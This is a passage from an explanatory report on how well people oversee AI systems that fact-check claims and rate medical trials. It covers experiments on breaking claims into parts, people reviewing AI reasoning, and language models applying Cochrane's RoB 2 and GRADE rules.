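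Accuracy fell most on a true claim about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who had served in the US Navy. The AI's advice was right, but the documents lacked the evidence to settle one of the claim's three parts. Accuracy was 79.6% among people who saw only a verdict and 50.0% among those who worked through the steps. This claim accounts for more than 60% of the second group's overall shortfall in accuracy when the AI's advice was right. People could mark a part "uncertain", but their final answer had to be true or false, and many seem to have answered "false" when evidence was missing. Allowing "can't tell" as a final answer might avoid much of that loss.

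He and colleagues also split the people who had worked through the steps into two halves by how accurately they had judged the steps. The better half got 70% of their final answers right and the worse half 58%. He and colleagues infer that the workflow succeeds when people give the steps proper consideration. But they measured accuracy rather than how much thought people gave the steps, and they didn't assign people to the halves at random. A careful reader will do better on both the steps and the final answer, and might have done just as well without any steps. Even the better half did no better than the whole verdict-only group, including its careless members. The two halves were about equally good at resisting wrong advice, with an RSR of 56% in one and 55% in the other. The better half got more final answers right mainly because they accepted more of the right advice.

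### When a workflow pays for itself

The calculation that the previous section used to choose between explanations and evidence works for any workflow. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *G* the number of points that the workflow adds to people's accuracy when the advice is wrong, and *L* the number it takes away when the advice is right. The workflow raises overall accuracy when

(1 − *a*) × *G* > *a* × *L*,

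which is the same as saying that *a* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Compared with seeing only a verdict, working through the steps has a *G* of 0.4 and an *L* of 6.8, so it helps only if the AI is right less than about 6% of the time. An overseer with an AI that inaccurate would do better to believe the opposite of its advice. Compared with seeing only the breakdown, working through the steps has a *G* of 10.0 and an *L* of 6.0, so the threshold is about 62%. The AI was right on 70% of these claims and, as expected, the group that worked through the steps scored about one point lower than the group that saw only the breakdown. Showing the breakdown without the work and adding the document ratings both lowered accuracy compared with a plain verdict, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so on these figures neither would help at any level of AI accuracy.

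The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following wrong advice is *k* times as bad as rejecting right advice, the left-hand side has to be multiplied by *k*. The Google DeepMind system in the previous section was right 87.7% of the time. With an AI that accurate, and if people respond to the steps as they did here, working through the breakdown would beat just seeing it when following wrong advice is more than about four times as bad. That may well be true for a claim about a drug dose, but probably isn't for one about a moth. The rule also leaves out the time the overseer spends on the steps, which counts against them.

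These thresholds are unreliable because *G* is based on three claims. Removing the Belmond claim raises the threshold for comparing steps with a plain verdict from 6% to 60%. A different choice of three claims could have supported almost any conclusion about wrong advice. The figure for the loss on right advice is somewhat more reliable because it is based on seven claims, though much of the loss comes from the claim about Haynes.

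The experiment has other limits, and they don't all favor the same conclusion. The AI was weak even by the standards of early 2024, when the researchers collected the data. A current system would be right more often, so by the break-even rule, having the overseer work through each step would be harder to justify, unless people could catch the system's rarer mistakes only by checking the parts. He and colleagues kept only claims that the AI had split correctly, so participants never had to deal with a bad split. The sub-claims were also largely independent, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments in which one step builds on the last.

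The AI had found the documents by searching for each sub-claim separately, so the verdict-only group also got any benefit that splitting brings to the search, as people do with an evidence-only display. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the extra work but not of splitting as a whole. Akhter and colleagues found that sub-claims help a machine only when each document is matched to its sub-claim and the labels for the sub-claims are reliable. The steps-worked group had the matched documents but got about a quarter of the labels wrong.

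Finally, everyone received £4 plus 5p for each correct answer, however many judgements their group had to make. A professional with more at stake might work through the steps more carefully.

### Looking for mistakes in an AI's reasoning

In three later experiments, people checked solutions that an AI had set out in steps. Most of the problems were school mathematics, where it is easier to say exactly which step is wrong.

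The most favourable result comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 students ten solutions each, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. Two of these revealed the solution one step at a time, as highlighted text or as a growing diagram, and the third laid it out like a computer program. Students using the interactive formats judged 80.6% to 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those given ordinary text, and were no slower.

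But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group managed. In terms of the break-even rule, the experiment measured *G* well but *L* hardly at all, since each student saw just one correct solution. Suspicion doesn't explain the whole gain, because students also had to say which step was wrong, and they found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. The interactive formats helped students locate errors, but they also included colour-coding and a summary of the problem, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the steps.

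Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a more even mixture, showing each of 80 people two right and two wrong solutions. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other saw steps that each stated their goal and premises, so that a reader could check one without remembering the rest. This group could also click to see which earlier steps each step relied on. People found this version more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More worrying, only 13 of the 37 people with self-contained steps ever correctly spotted a mistake, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group, though this difference also fell just short of significance. The self-contained solutions were about three times as long because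 their steps repeated context.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), people's preference for a breakdown was again a poor guide to how well it helped them. Fifty people saw the same solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. Asked which format best supported critical evaluation, more of them chose the one that split the problem into sub-problems than any other. But with that format they wrongly reported errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step text. When there was an error, they found the right step slightly less often (90.5% compared with 95.5%). The false-alarm percentages seem to represent about 5 in 24 solutions and 2 in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as the extra "false" answers in the experiment by He and colleagues.

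### What a single judgement misses

People may be too lenient when they judge a whole text, even if judging its parts makes them too ready to find fault. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied sets of AI-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five AI models judge each sentence separately, then tested whether the human labels followed the worst sentence, as the definition requires, or the average of all the sentences.

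In two of the four collections, the human labels matched the average sentence score better than the worst one for all five models. In the other two, they did so for three of the five. A mostly accurate summary with one error could therefore be labelled faithful. The models also make mistakes, and a single false alarm distorts the worst score more than the average. So Zhang and colleagues also had a person check a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and 61 were unsupported.

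The best reason for making an overseer judge the parts is that someone who has to judge the population figure in the buffalo claim separately can't accept it just because the rest of the sentence sounds right. The method should help most with long texts, where splitting also helps machines most. The claims in the experiment by He and colleagues were one sentence long, so most people could probably keep all three parts in mind anyway.

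### Judges who see only one step

An overseer who works through every step still sees the whole claim, unlike the judges in Ought's published test (2020), who each saw only one step of an argument. Ought began with experiments in which participants broke down tasks, then moved on to breaking down the evaluation (*What we do and why*, 2019).

For the test, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step. The judges estimated how likely their step's conclusion was to be true, given the sub-claims or quotations offered for it. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

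| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the last row, the overseer accepts few arguments and is nearly always right when it does, but Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data, separately for each row, to keep false acceptances low. The last row's rule took almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With a more natural rule, which took an estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to be above 50%, accuracy fell to 59% and four in ten of the accepted claims were false. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that the result depended heavily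 on how Ought combined their estimates. The experiment also didn't show that splitting the argument into sub-claims worked better than giving one person the claim and a few quotations.

In one case, the judges mistakenly accepted a claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who had read the review would have known this, since it mentioned that one of the activists had finished college. The judges hadn't read it, and no single short quotation would have corrected their mistake.

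In another case, a reviewer was pleased that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere. The argument concluded that the reviewer was pleased that the film's *political statement* was spreading, when the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The sub-claims were all broadly consistent with the conclusion, but the judges didn't notice that none of them supported the words "political statement". People are fairly good at seeing that evidence is weak, but much worse at noticing that it is missing. Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances that Ought examined.

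True claims failed for the opposite reason. A reviewer can make clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, and an argument built from short quotations then looks weak at every step. An overseer who checks an argument in parts should therefore be able to open the full source.

### When the parts are easier than the whole

Psychologists and forecasters studied the same question long before language models, using quantities instead of claims. Asked how many car accidents happen in the United States each year, a person can guess the total or estimate several simpler numbers and multiply them. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities in one way or the other. They measured error as a ratio, so that 2 means that an estimate was twice or half the true figure. Six of the ten were:

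| Quantity | Typical error, guessed whole | Typical error, built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The method helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or more, which people have little feel for. For example, an earlier paper by Armstrong misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and later authors repeated the error. The method made estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. On the large quantities, it typically improved estimates by a factor of three or four, which is a large gain but less than the roughly twentyfold one MacGregor and Armstrong describe. They subtracted one error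 ratio from the other instead of dividing them.

They name three conditions for splitting a problem. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts shouldn't all be in the same direction. If the estimates of two factors are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second condition. People's estimates of each part varied as widely as their estimates of the total, so splitting the question only added more sources of error.

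In a numerical estimate, an overestimate of one factor can cancel an underestimate of another, but in fact-checking a single false part makes the whole claim false. That makes it even more important for the parts to be easy to judge. With the AI's help, the verdict-only group in the experiment by He and colleagues accepted 75% of the true claims. To match that by judging three parts independently and requiring all of them to hold, a person would have to be right on each part about 91% of the time, and the participants managed 73%. People may well reach 91% on sub-claims that one sentence in a source can settle. They probably won't when judging whether a trial's patients were similar enough to the person asking, given how often the clinicians in the Reddit study disagreed about that.

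MacGregor and Armstrong advise testing a problem on about 20 people before deciding to split it, and keeping the single question if answers to the parts vary more than answers to the whole. The designer of a fact-checking screen could run a similar test on claims whose truth is already known, with some people judging whole claims and others judging the parts. The test should include both true and false claims with right AI advice, and both with wrong advice. Otherwise, a workflow that only makes people say "false" more often could appear to help them find mistakes.

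## Rating individual studies with fixed questions

After a system finds trials relevant to a claim, someone has to decide how much to trust each one. Cochrane already publishes a way to break this decision into parts. Its risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, gives reviewers 22 questions to ask about a randomised trial and fixed rules for turning the answers into a rating. A program can apply the rules, so people can separate a system's mistakes in reading a trial from its mistakes in combining the answers.

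### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 rates one result of a trial rather than the whole trial. In Cochrane's example, a trial's count of deaths at the end of treatment is at low risk of bias, but its count two years later is at high risk, perhaps because the researchers have lost touch with many patients by then.

Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe the five domains that the tool covers:

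- *Randomisation:* whether chance decided who got which treatment, and whether staff could foresee the next assignment.
- *Deviations from the intended treatment:* whether being in a trial changed the care that people received, and whether the researchers analysed everyone in the group that chance had put them in.
- *Missing data:* whether people without results might have differed from the rest.
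- *Measurement:* whether whoever recorded the outcome knew who had received which treatment, and whether this could have swayed them.
- *Selective reporting:* whether the researchers picked this result from several because of how it came out.

Each domain has three to seven signalling questions. Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and they skip some questions depending on earlier answers. "Probably yes" has the same effect as "yes", but shows that the reviewer made a judgement instead of finding firm evidence. A rule then converts the answers into a proposed rating for the domain: low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers can override this rating if they give a reason.

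A study's overall rating is generally that of its worst domain. The one exception is that if several domains raise some concerns, reviewers may decide that together they amount to high risk.

### An invented trial

Suppose that researchers give vitamin C to 100 people who have just caught a cold and a placebo to another 100, and ask them all to record their symptoms in a diary. In this invented trial, 78 people in the vitamin C group and 96 in the placebo group return their diaries. Their colds lasted five days on average with vitamin C and six with the placebo. A reviewer would work through the missing-data domain like this (the questions are paraphrased):

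| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nearly all participants have results? | No | 26 of 200 diaries are missing |
| Is there evidence that the missing results didn't bias the finding? | No | The researchers ran no analysis to test this |
| Could a result be missing because of what it would have shown? | Yes | Someone with a long cold may give up on the diary |
| Is it likely that this happened? | Probably yes | Most of the 22 missing from the vitamin C group said they had left because they weren't getting better |

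The rating is high risk. It would have been low if the answer to either of the first two questions had been "yes", or if the answer to the third had been "no", for example because a courier had lost one clinic's diaries. If the same small number of people had dropped out of each group for the same reasons, the fourth answer might have been "probably no", which leads to a rating of "some concerns".

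The rating is justified because the missing colds could account for nearly all of the apparent benefit. If the 22 missing colds in the vitamin C group lasted nine days on average, and the four in the placebo group lasted six, the true averages are 5.9 and 6.0 days. Even if the other four domains are at low risk, the result is at high risk overall.

An error early in a domain can also do more damage than one at the end. A system that misread the numbers and answered "yes" to the first question would skip the other three and rate the domain low.

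### Ten models and the rules

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic*, tested how well ten language models follow these rules. Their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, contains 860 trials, but only 201 of them have RoB 2 assessments. The consistency scores come from 626 assessments of results from those 201 trials. The best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| What the model did | How often |
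|---|---|
| Skipped a follow-up question exactly when the rules said to | 98.88% of follow-up questions |
| Gave a domain the rating that its own answers implied | 87.61% of domains |
| Gave the overall rating that its own domain ratings implied | 99.64% of assessments |
| Did all of this without a slip | 45.13% of assessments |

None of these figures measures whether the model's answers were right. The first measures only whether the model skipped correctly, so a model could score 100% on it while misreading every trial. The last counts assessments in which every step followed from the model's own earlier steps.

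Huang, Tang and colleagues explain the fall from 98.88% to 45.13% as small early errors that compound. Their figures point to a simpler cause. RoB 2 has ten follow-up questions, and 0.9888¹⁰ is 0.89, so skipping errors should spoil only about one assessment in nine, as in fact they did. Most of the loss comes from the domain ratings:

| Domain | Rating matched the model's own answers |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 95.13% |
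| Deviations from the intended treatment | 58.48% |
| Missing data | 87.91% |
| Measurement | 97.47% |
| Selective reporting | 99.10% |

The product of these is 0.47, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five ratings matched (46.75%). If the model had been perfectly consistent on deviations, the product would have been 0.81. Deviations was also the least consistent domain for eight of the ten models.

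Some of these inconsistencies may come from errors in the benchmark. In one of the paper's examples, patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, but the model found no deviations, judged the analysis appropriate and rated the domain low risk. The benchmark required "some concerns", although Cochrane's rule appears to give "low" for those answers. The benchmark's conditions for two of the domain's follow-up questions also differ slightly from Cochrane's. In another example, the model had found some concerns in four domains and rated the result high risk overall. The benchmark counted this as an error, although Higgins and colleagues allow this exception. Overall ratings rarely failed the test, so the second problem hardly affects the 45.13%, but the first could affect it a lot.

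### Let a program do the rating

A designer can have the model answer only the signalling questions and use a short program to apply the rules that turn the answers into ratings. The ratings are then always consistent with the answers, so the overseer only has to check those.

This also seems to make the ratings more accurate. Huang, Tang and colleagues compared both kinds of rating with those of expert reviewers for eight of the models. Ratings computed by rule agreed with the experts more often for all eight, though the gain ranged from less than half a point for two models to 23.5 points for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 2.9 points overall, from 67.9% to 70.8%, but 11 points on deviations. Another table in the paper seems to show that Gemini's direct ratings were right more often than its computed ones. That table can't be correct as it stands, because it lists 805 cases in which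 exactly one of the two ratings was right, but the consistency scores imply that the two ratings differed in only about 343.

An earlier study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials and reported a larger gain. For the 20 trials where the question was what happens to people who follow the treatment as instructed, computing the rating for deviations raised agreement with human reviewers from 55% to 95%. But the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so always answering "high" would also have scored 95%. For the other 20, which asked about the effect of being assigned to a treatment, the gain was only 2.5 points. That computing the ratings takes almost no extra work is a stronger reason to do it than the size of these gains.

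Computing the ratings also changes which domains most need a person's attention. Gemini was most inconsistent on deviations, but once a program computed the ratings, its agreement with the experts was lowest on missing data (63%), followed by deviations (68%), and highest on measurement (84%). The gap between the lowest two could be due to chance, so an overseer should probably check both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with the same two domains. It answered 83% of the signalling questions correctly on average, but fell below 70% on two follow-up questions about missing data. Many of those errors began when the model misread how many people had joined or finished the trial. It also did badly on two follow-up questions about deviations, though too few trials reached those questions to measure this properly.

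### How often models and reviewers agree

Two other studies compared a model's ratings with those in published Cochrane reviews. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, used RoB 2 on 100 trials. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, used Cochrane's older tool on 75 trials and gave the model only the methods section of each article. The table compares these results with agreement between people using RoB 2. The figures for groups of four reviewers come from two studies by Silvia Minozzi and colleagues, which Eisele-Metzger and colleagues summarise.

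| Who rated the trials | Agreement on the overall rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and Cochrane reviewers | 41% | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane reviewers (older tool) | 51% | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three trained reviewers | 65–70% | Not given |
| Four reviewers, 70 trials on unrelated topics | Not given | 0.16 |
| Four reviewers, one topic, before agreeing on instructions | Not given | −0.15 |
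| The same four reviewers, with written instructions for the topic | Not given | 0.42 |
| Three reviewers after a week's training together, 20 trials | Not given | 0.57 |

The studies calculated kappa in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the first two models agreed with reviewers about as well as reviewers without shared instructions agreed with each other, and much less well than reviewers who had prepared together. Rose and colleagues judge ChatGPT more favorably because they compare its 51% with a range of 16% to 81% for human reviewers, but the 16% appears to be the kappa of 0.16 from the table, mistaken for a percentage.

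Similar kappas don't mean that the models were as good as the people. Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers chose opposite ends of the scale in 18 domain ratings. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues rechecked those trials and sided with the reviewers six times and never with Claude. In the other 12 cases, they would have chosen "some concerns". Claude was too lenient in nearly all 18. ChatGPT's percentage agreement looks poor compared with calling every trial high risk, which would have matched reviewers 71% of the time (53 of 75 trials).

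All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are better evidence of which judgements are difficult than of how often a current system would get them right. For example, ChatGPT agreed with reviewers 79% of the time on randomisation, which an article usually describes in a sentence or two.

### High agreement, low consistency

A system can agree closely with experts and still contradict itself, because the overall rating depends mostly on the worst domain. Suppose a model's answers imply some concerns about deviations, but it rates that domain low risk. If it also finds some concerns about selective reporting, as the experts do, its overall rating is "some concerns", the same as theirs, so the contradiction doesn't affect the agreement statistic. The consistency score, however, counts the whole assessment as a failure. Like the chance of accepting a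 true claim with many parts, this score falls quickly as steps are added, because every step has to succeed.

A model can also follow the rule for combining domains and still disagree with human reviewers. Only two of Claude 2's 100 overall ratings clearly broke the rule, but 59 differed from the Cochrane reviewers' ratings, because its domain ratings were often wrong. An overseer therefore needs to measure both consistency with the rule and agreement with the reviewers. A program can fix inconsistent ratings, but if agreement is low, somebody has to check the answers and possibly the questions.

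### When the question is at fault

Reviewers sometimes disagree because a question has two reasonable readings, and rereading the trial can't settle these disagreements. Suppose patients rate their own pain and know which treatment they had, but the researcher who collects the forms doesn't know. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that some Cochrane reviewers treated the outcome as protected from bias because the researcher was unaware. Their own reviewers treated it as exposed because the patients were the ones measuring the pain. The two groups also differed over trials whose articles didn't describe how staff hid the next treatment assignment. Some Cochrane reviewers gave an experienced research team the benefit of the doubt, which RoB 2 permits, while the other reviewers relied on what was in the article.

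In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues at Utrecht University (2026) used disagreements of this kind to find bad questions in a checklist. The checklist has 21 yes-or-no items and is meant for studies that group people by how something, such as their symptoms, changes over time. It covers how fully a study reports its methods, not its risk of bias. Five language models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated.

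The AI systems agreed with the experts almost perfectly on some items and about 10% of the time on the worst. One item asked whether a study reported the size of each group "for all models tested", meaning all the statistical models that its researchers had tried. The AI systems tended to answer "yes" if they found the sizes for one model, while the experts required them for all. Van der Kuil and colleagues split the item in two, one about the final statistical model and one about the rest. They made other vague items more specific after consulting eight experts, and dropped four items.

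Kappa across the five models and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Not all of the increase is due to better wording, since dropping the items that cause the most disagreement raises the average by itself. The best model, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the experts more on individual items (its kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73), but the checklist is also meant for ranking studies from best to worst reported, and the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

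Even so, the method needs few resources, and the finding fits the results for human reviewers, whose kappa on RoB 2 rose from below zero to 0.42 once they used written instructions for their topic. If several models and a careful person keep answering the same signalling question differently, a designer should check its wording before blaming the models or the person. RoB 2's wording is fixed, so the practical remedy is a page of instructions on how to apply it to the topic.

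### Reviewing answers beside the evidence

In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built a website that divides the work roughly this way. A reviewer uploads a trial report. For each signalling question, the site shows the three paragraphs that match it best, a model's answer and a short explanation. The reviewer can accept or change the answer, edit the explanation, mark paragraphs as useful or not, and add others from the report. The site then computes the ratings by rule.

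Two experts used it to assess 276 trials in child health, with GPT-3.5 supplying the answers. They replaced 42.4% of the answers and edited 28.7% of the explanations. The system on its own would have rated 101 trials high risk, but the experts rated only 47 that way. In tests on a separate set of trials, stronger models also tended to answer "no information" when the evidence was there. Claude 2 erred in the opposite direction, so an overseer needs to know whether their own system tends to be too strict or too lenient.

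The experts didn't accept everything they saw, but that doesn't show they caught the right errors. Chintalapati and colleagues had no group assessing the same trials without the model's answers, and they acknowledge that seeing an answer first may have influenced the experts. The Google DeepMind experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because the AI's reasoning and judgements led people to repeat its mistakes. An obvious test would be a version of the site that showed the paragraphs first and the model's answer only after reviewers had given their own.

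When human reviewers had marked the passage that supported an answer, the site's search included it in the top three paragraphs only 46% of the time. An overseer who reads only those three will therefore often miss it, though other paragraphs may sometimes have supported the answer equally well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered more questions correctly with the whole article than with three paragraphs, which is another reason to let overseers open the full source.

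Finding the right sentence doesn't guarantee the right rating either. Huang, Tang and colleagues compared the sentences that models chose as evidence with the ones reviewers had quoted, using the other 659 trials in their benchmark, which reviewers had rated with Cochrane's older tool. Even when the sentences nearly coincided, the models' ratings differed from the reviewers' in 19% to 40% of cases. The paper also calls 32% to 48% of all ratings "blind guesses", meaning that the rating was right but the evidence didn't match the reviewers'. This label is too harsh. In the paper's own example, the question was whether missing data could have biased a trial of treatments for a skin disease. The reviewer had quoted a sentence about how many patients the researchers decided to recruit. The model chose two sentences about how they handled missing data and whom they included in the analysis, which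 seem more relevant.

### What a non-expert can check

Many of the models' errors were ones that an attentive reader could catch without medical training. In one trial, a psychologist had drawn up the random sequence with the RAND function in Microsoft Excel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted this and then answered that there was no information on whether the sequence was random. Other questions call for knowledge of the disease, the treatment or trial methods:

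| Domain | What anyone can look up | What usually needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | How the researchers drew the sequence | Whether differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong |
| Deviations | Whether patients and staff knew who got which treatment | Whether the trial itself changed people's care, and whether that affected the result |
| Missing data | How many people joined and how many have results | Whether people are missing because of how they fared |
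| Measurement | Who recorded the outcome | Whether knowing the treatment could have swayed them |
| Selective reporting | Whether a dated plan names the same outcome | Whether the researchers had other reasonable analyses to choose from |

This division is an inference from where models and reviewers went wrong, since none of these studies tested non-experts. Experts aren't always reliable on the right-hand column either. The three reviewers who had trained together for a week reached a kappa of only 0.27 on deviations in the trials about assignment to a treatment. If an expert disagrees with the system on that domain, the overseer has learned that the point is arguable and should see the reasons on both sides before choosing between them.

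How much an overseer has to check also depends on the rating. If a single domain puts a result at high risk, the overseer can confirm the overall rating by confirming that domain, without checking the other four. In the invented trial, a non-expert could spend a couple of minutes counting the missing diaries and reading why people had left. A low-risk rating takes more work to confirm, because an error in any of the five domains could overturn it.

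## Grading the certainty of the whole body of evidence

An overseer can't judge from ratings of single trials alone how sure to be of the answer. A sound trial of 30 people may be too small to settle anything, and several flawed trials can still settle a good deal if it's clear which way the flaws would push the result. GRADE rates all the studies together. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that the GRADE guidance, spread over 20 years of separate papers, had become outdated and badly organised. Guyatt's group therefore published a simplified version in seven parts, Core GRADE, and the rules below come from it.

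### The procedure

A rater grades one outcome at a time, and starts by choosing whether to grade the statement that the treatment has some effect or the statement that the effect is big enough to matter. The second choice requires a minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the pooled estimate is larger than that, the rater grades the certainty that the effect is important. If it is smaller, the rater grades the certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference.

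Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from people who don't in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. The rater then considers five reasons to lower the grade, each by one level or sometimes two:

| Reason | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flawed studies carry most of the weight, and their flaws could explain the result |
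| Inconsistency | The studies' results differ and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The studies tested different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The range of plausible effects includes both important and unimportant ones |
| Publication bias | Studies with unfavourable results are probably missing |

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the rater sort the studies into low and high risk of bias. If the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the weight in the pooled result, the rater keeps all the studies and usually lowers the grade. Otherwise, the rater compares the two groups' results. If they are similar, the flaws have probably done little harm, so the rater keeps all the studies and doesn't lower the grade. If they differ, the rater drops the high-risk studies. For example, in a review of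 steroids for pneumonia, the high-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days and the low-risk trials found 1.0 day, so the reviewers used only the low-risk result.

The rater also considers which direction a flaw would bias the result. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking it and could easily have blamed it for unrelated symptoms. People on the drug still had no more side effects than people not taking it. The lack of blinding can't explain that result, so the reviewers didn't lower the grade.

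Imprecision depends on the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. In another review of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt and colleagues point out that a rater would lower the grade if they considered 10 deaths the smallest important difference, but not if they chose 5. If the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the rater usually lowers the grade by two levels. If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than 40%, the studies together should also include at least as many people as one properly planned trial would need, because later research often fails to confirm early reports of large effects.

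Publication bias is the hardest to judge, since the rater has to guess whether studies are missing. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. All but one of the 38 trials with positive results were published, but 22 of the 36 with negative or questionable results were not, and another 11 were published as positive. Statistical checks for missing studies need at least ten trials and are unreliable even then. A rater should be suspicious when all the trials are small and industry paid for most of them.

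The rater can also raise the grade of evidence from non-randomised studies, provided they haven't already lowered it. They consider raising it by one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies one level. A rater can also raise the grade if a bigger dose brings a bigger effect, but this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the real cause.

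Each of the four final levels has standard wording. Raters write that a treatment "has" a benefit when certainty is high, "likely has" one when it is moderate, and "may have" one when it is low. When certainty is very low, they say only that they are very uncertain. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that a rater who can't decide whether to lower certainty by one level or two should ask whether "likely" or "may" fits better. This is slightly circular, since the grade is supposed to determine the wording.

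### Vitamin C, graded

Cochrane's summary of its 2013 review, *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, gives effect sizes for the four questions but no grades. Hemilä and Chalker, who wrote the review, later sent Cochrane an update with a GRADE table. Cochrane rejected the update in 2017, so its grades are only Hemilä and Chalker's own. The grades also apply to slightly different data, mostly from trials of at least 1 gram a day. The last column below illustrates how the Core GRADE rules might apply and is not a published rating.

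| Question | Result in 2013, with 95% interval | Rejected update | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use, catching a cold, people in general | 0.97 times the risk with placebo (0.94 to 1.00), 10,708 people | Moderate | High, for little or no difference |
| Daily use, catching a cold, extreme physical stress | 0.48 times the risk (0.35 to 0.64), 598 people | High | Moderate, for a benefit |
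| Daily use, length of a cold | 8% shorter in adults (3% to 12%), 14% in children (7% to 21%) | High | Moderate, for some shortening |
| Use from the first symptoms, length of a cold | No consistent effect, 3,249 colds | High | Moderate, for little or no difference |

**People in general.** Suppose half of the people taking a placebo catch a cold during a trial. Vitamin C would then spare 15 people in 1,000 a cold, with a plausible range from 0 to 30. A rater who thinks daily tablets are worthwhile only if they spare at least 50 people wouldn't lower the grade. A rater who would accept 20 would lower it to moderate. Hemilä and Chalker also arrived at moderate, but they did so because some trials had found a benefit in certain kinds of participant, so the average might not hold for everyone. In GRADE, inconsistency usually means differences between trials, and these trials agreed closely.

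In the five trials of people under extreme physical stress, the 52% reduction in colds triggers the sample-size check. Their 598 participants would be enough for a trial planned in the usual way, to detect a 25% reduction four times out of five, only if at least about 45% of the placebo group caught colds. To detect a 20% reduction, which the rules also allow, the figure rises to 57%. Two careful raters could therefore differ by a level because they assumed different rates of colds. Five trials are also too few for the statistical checks on publication bias, and the update notes that trials seldom reported who had funded them. If the question is about someone who jogs twice a week, a rater would probably lower the grade again for indirectness.

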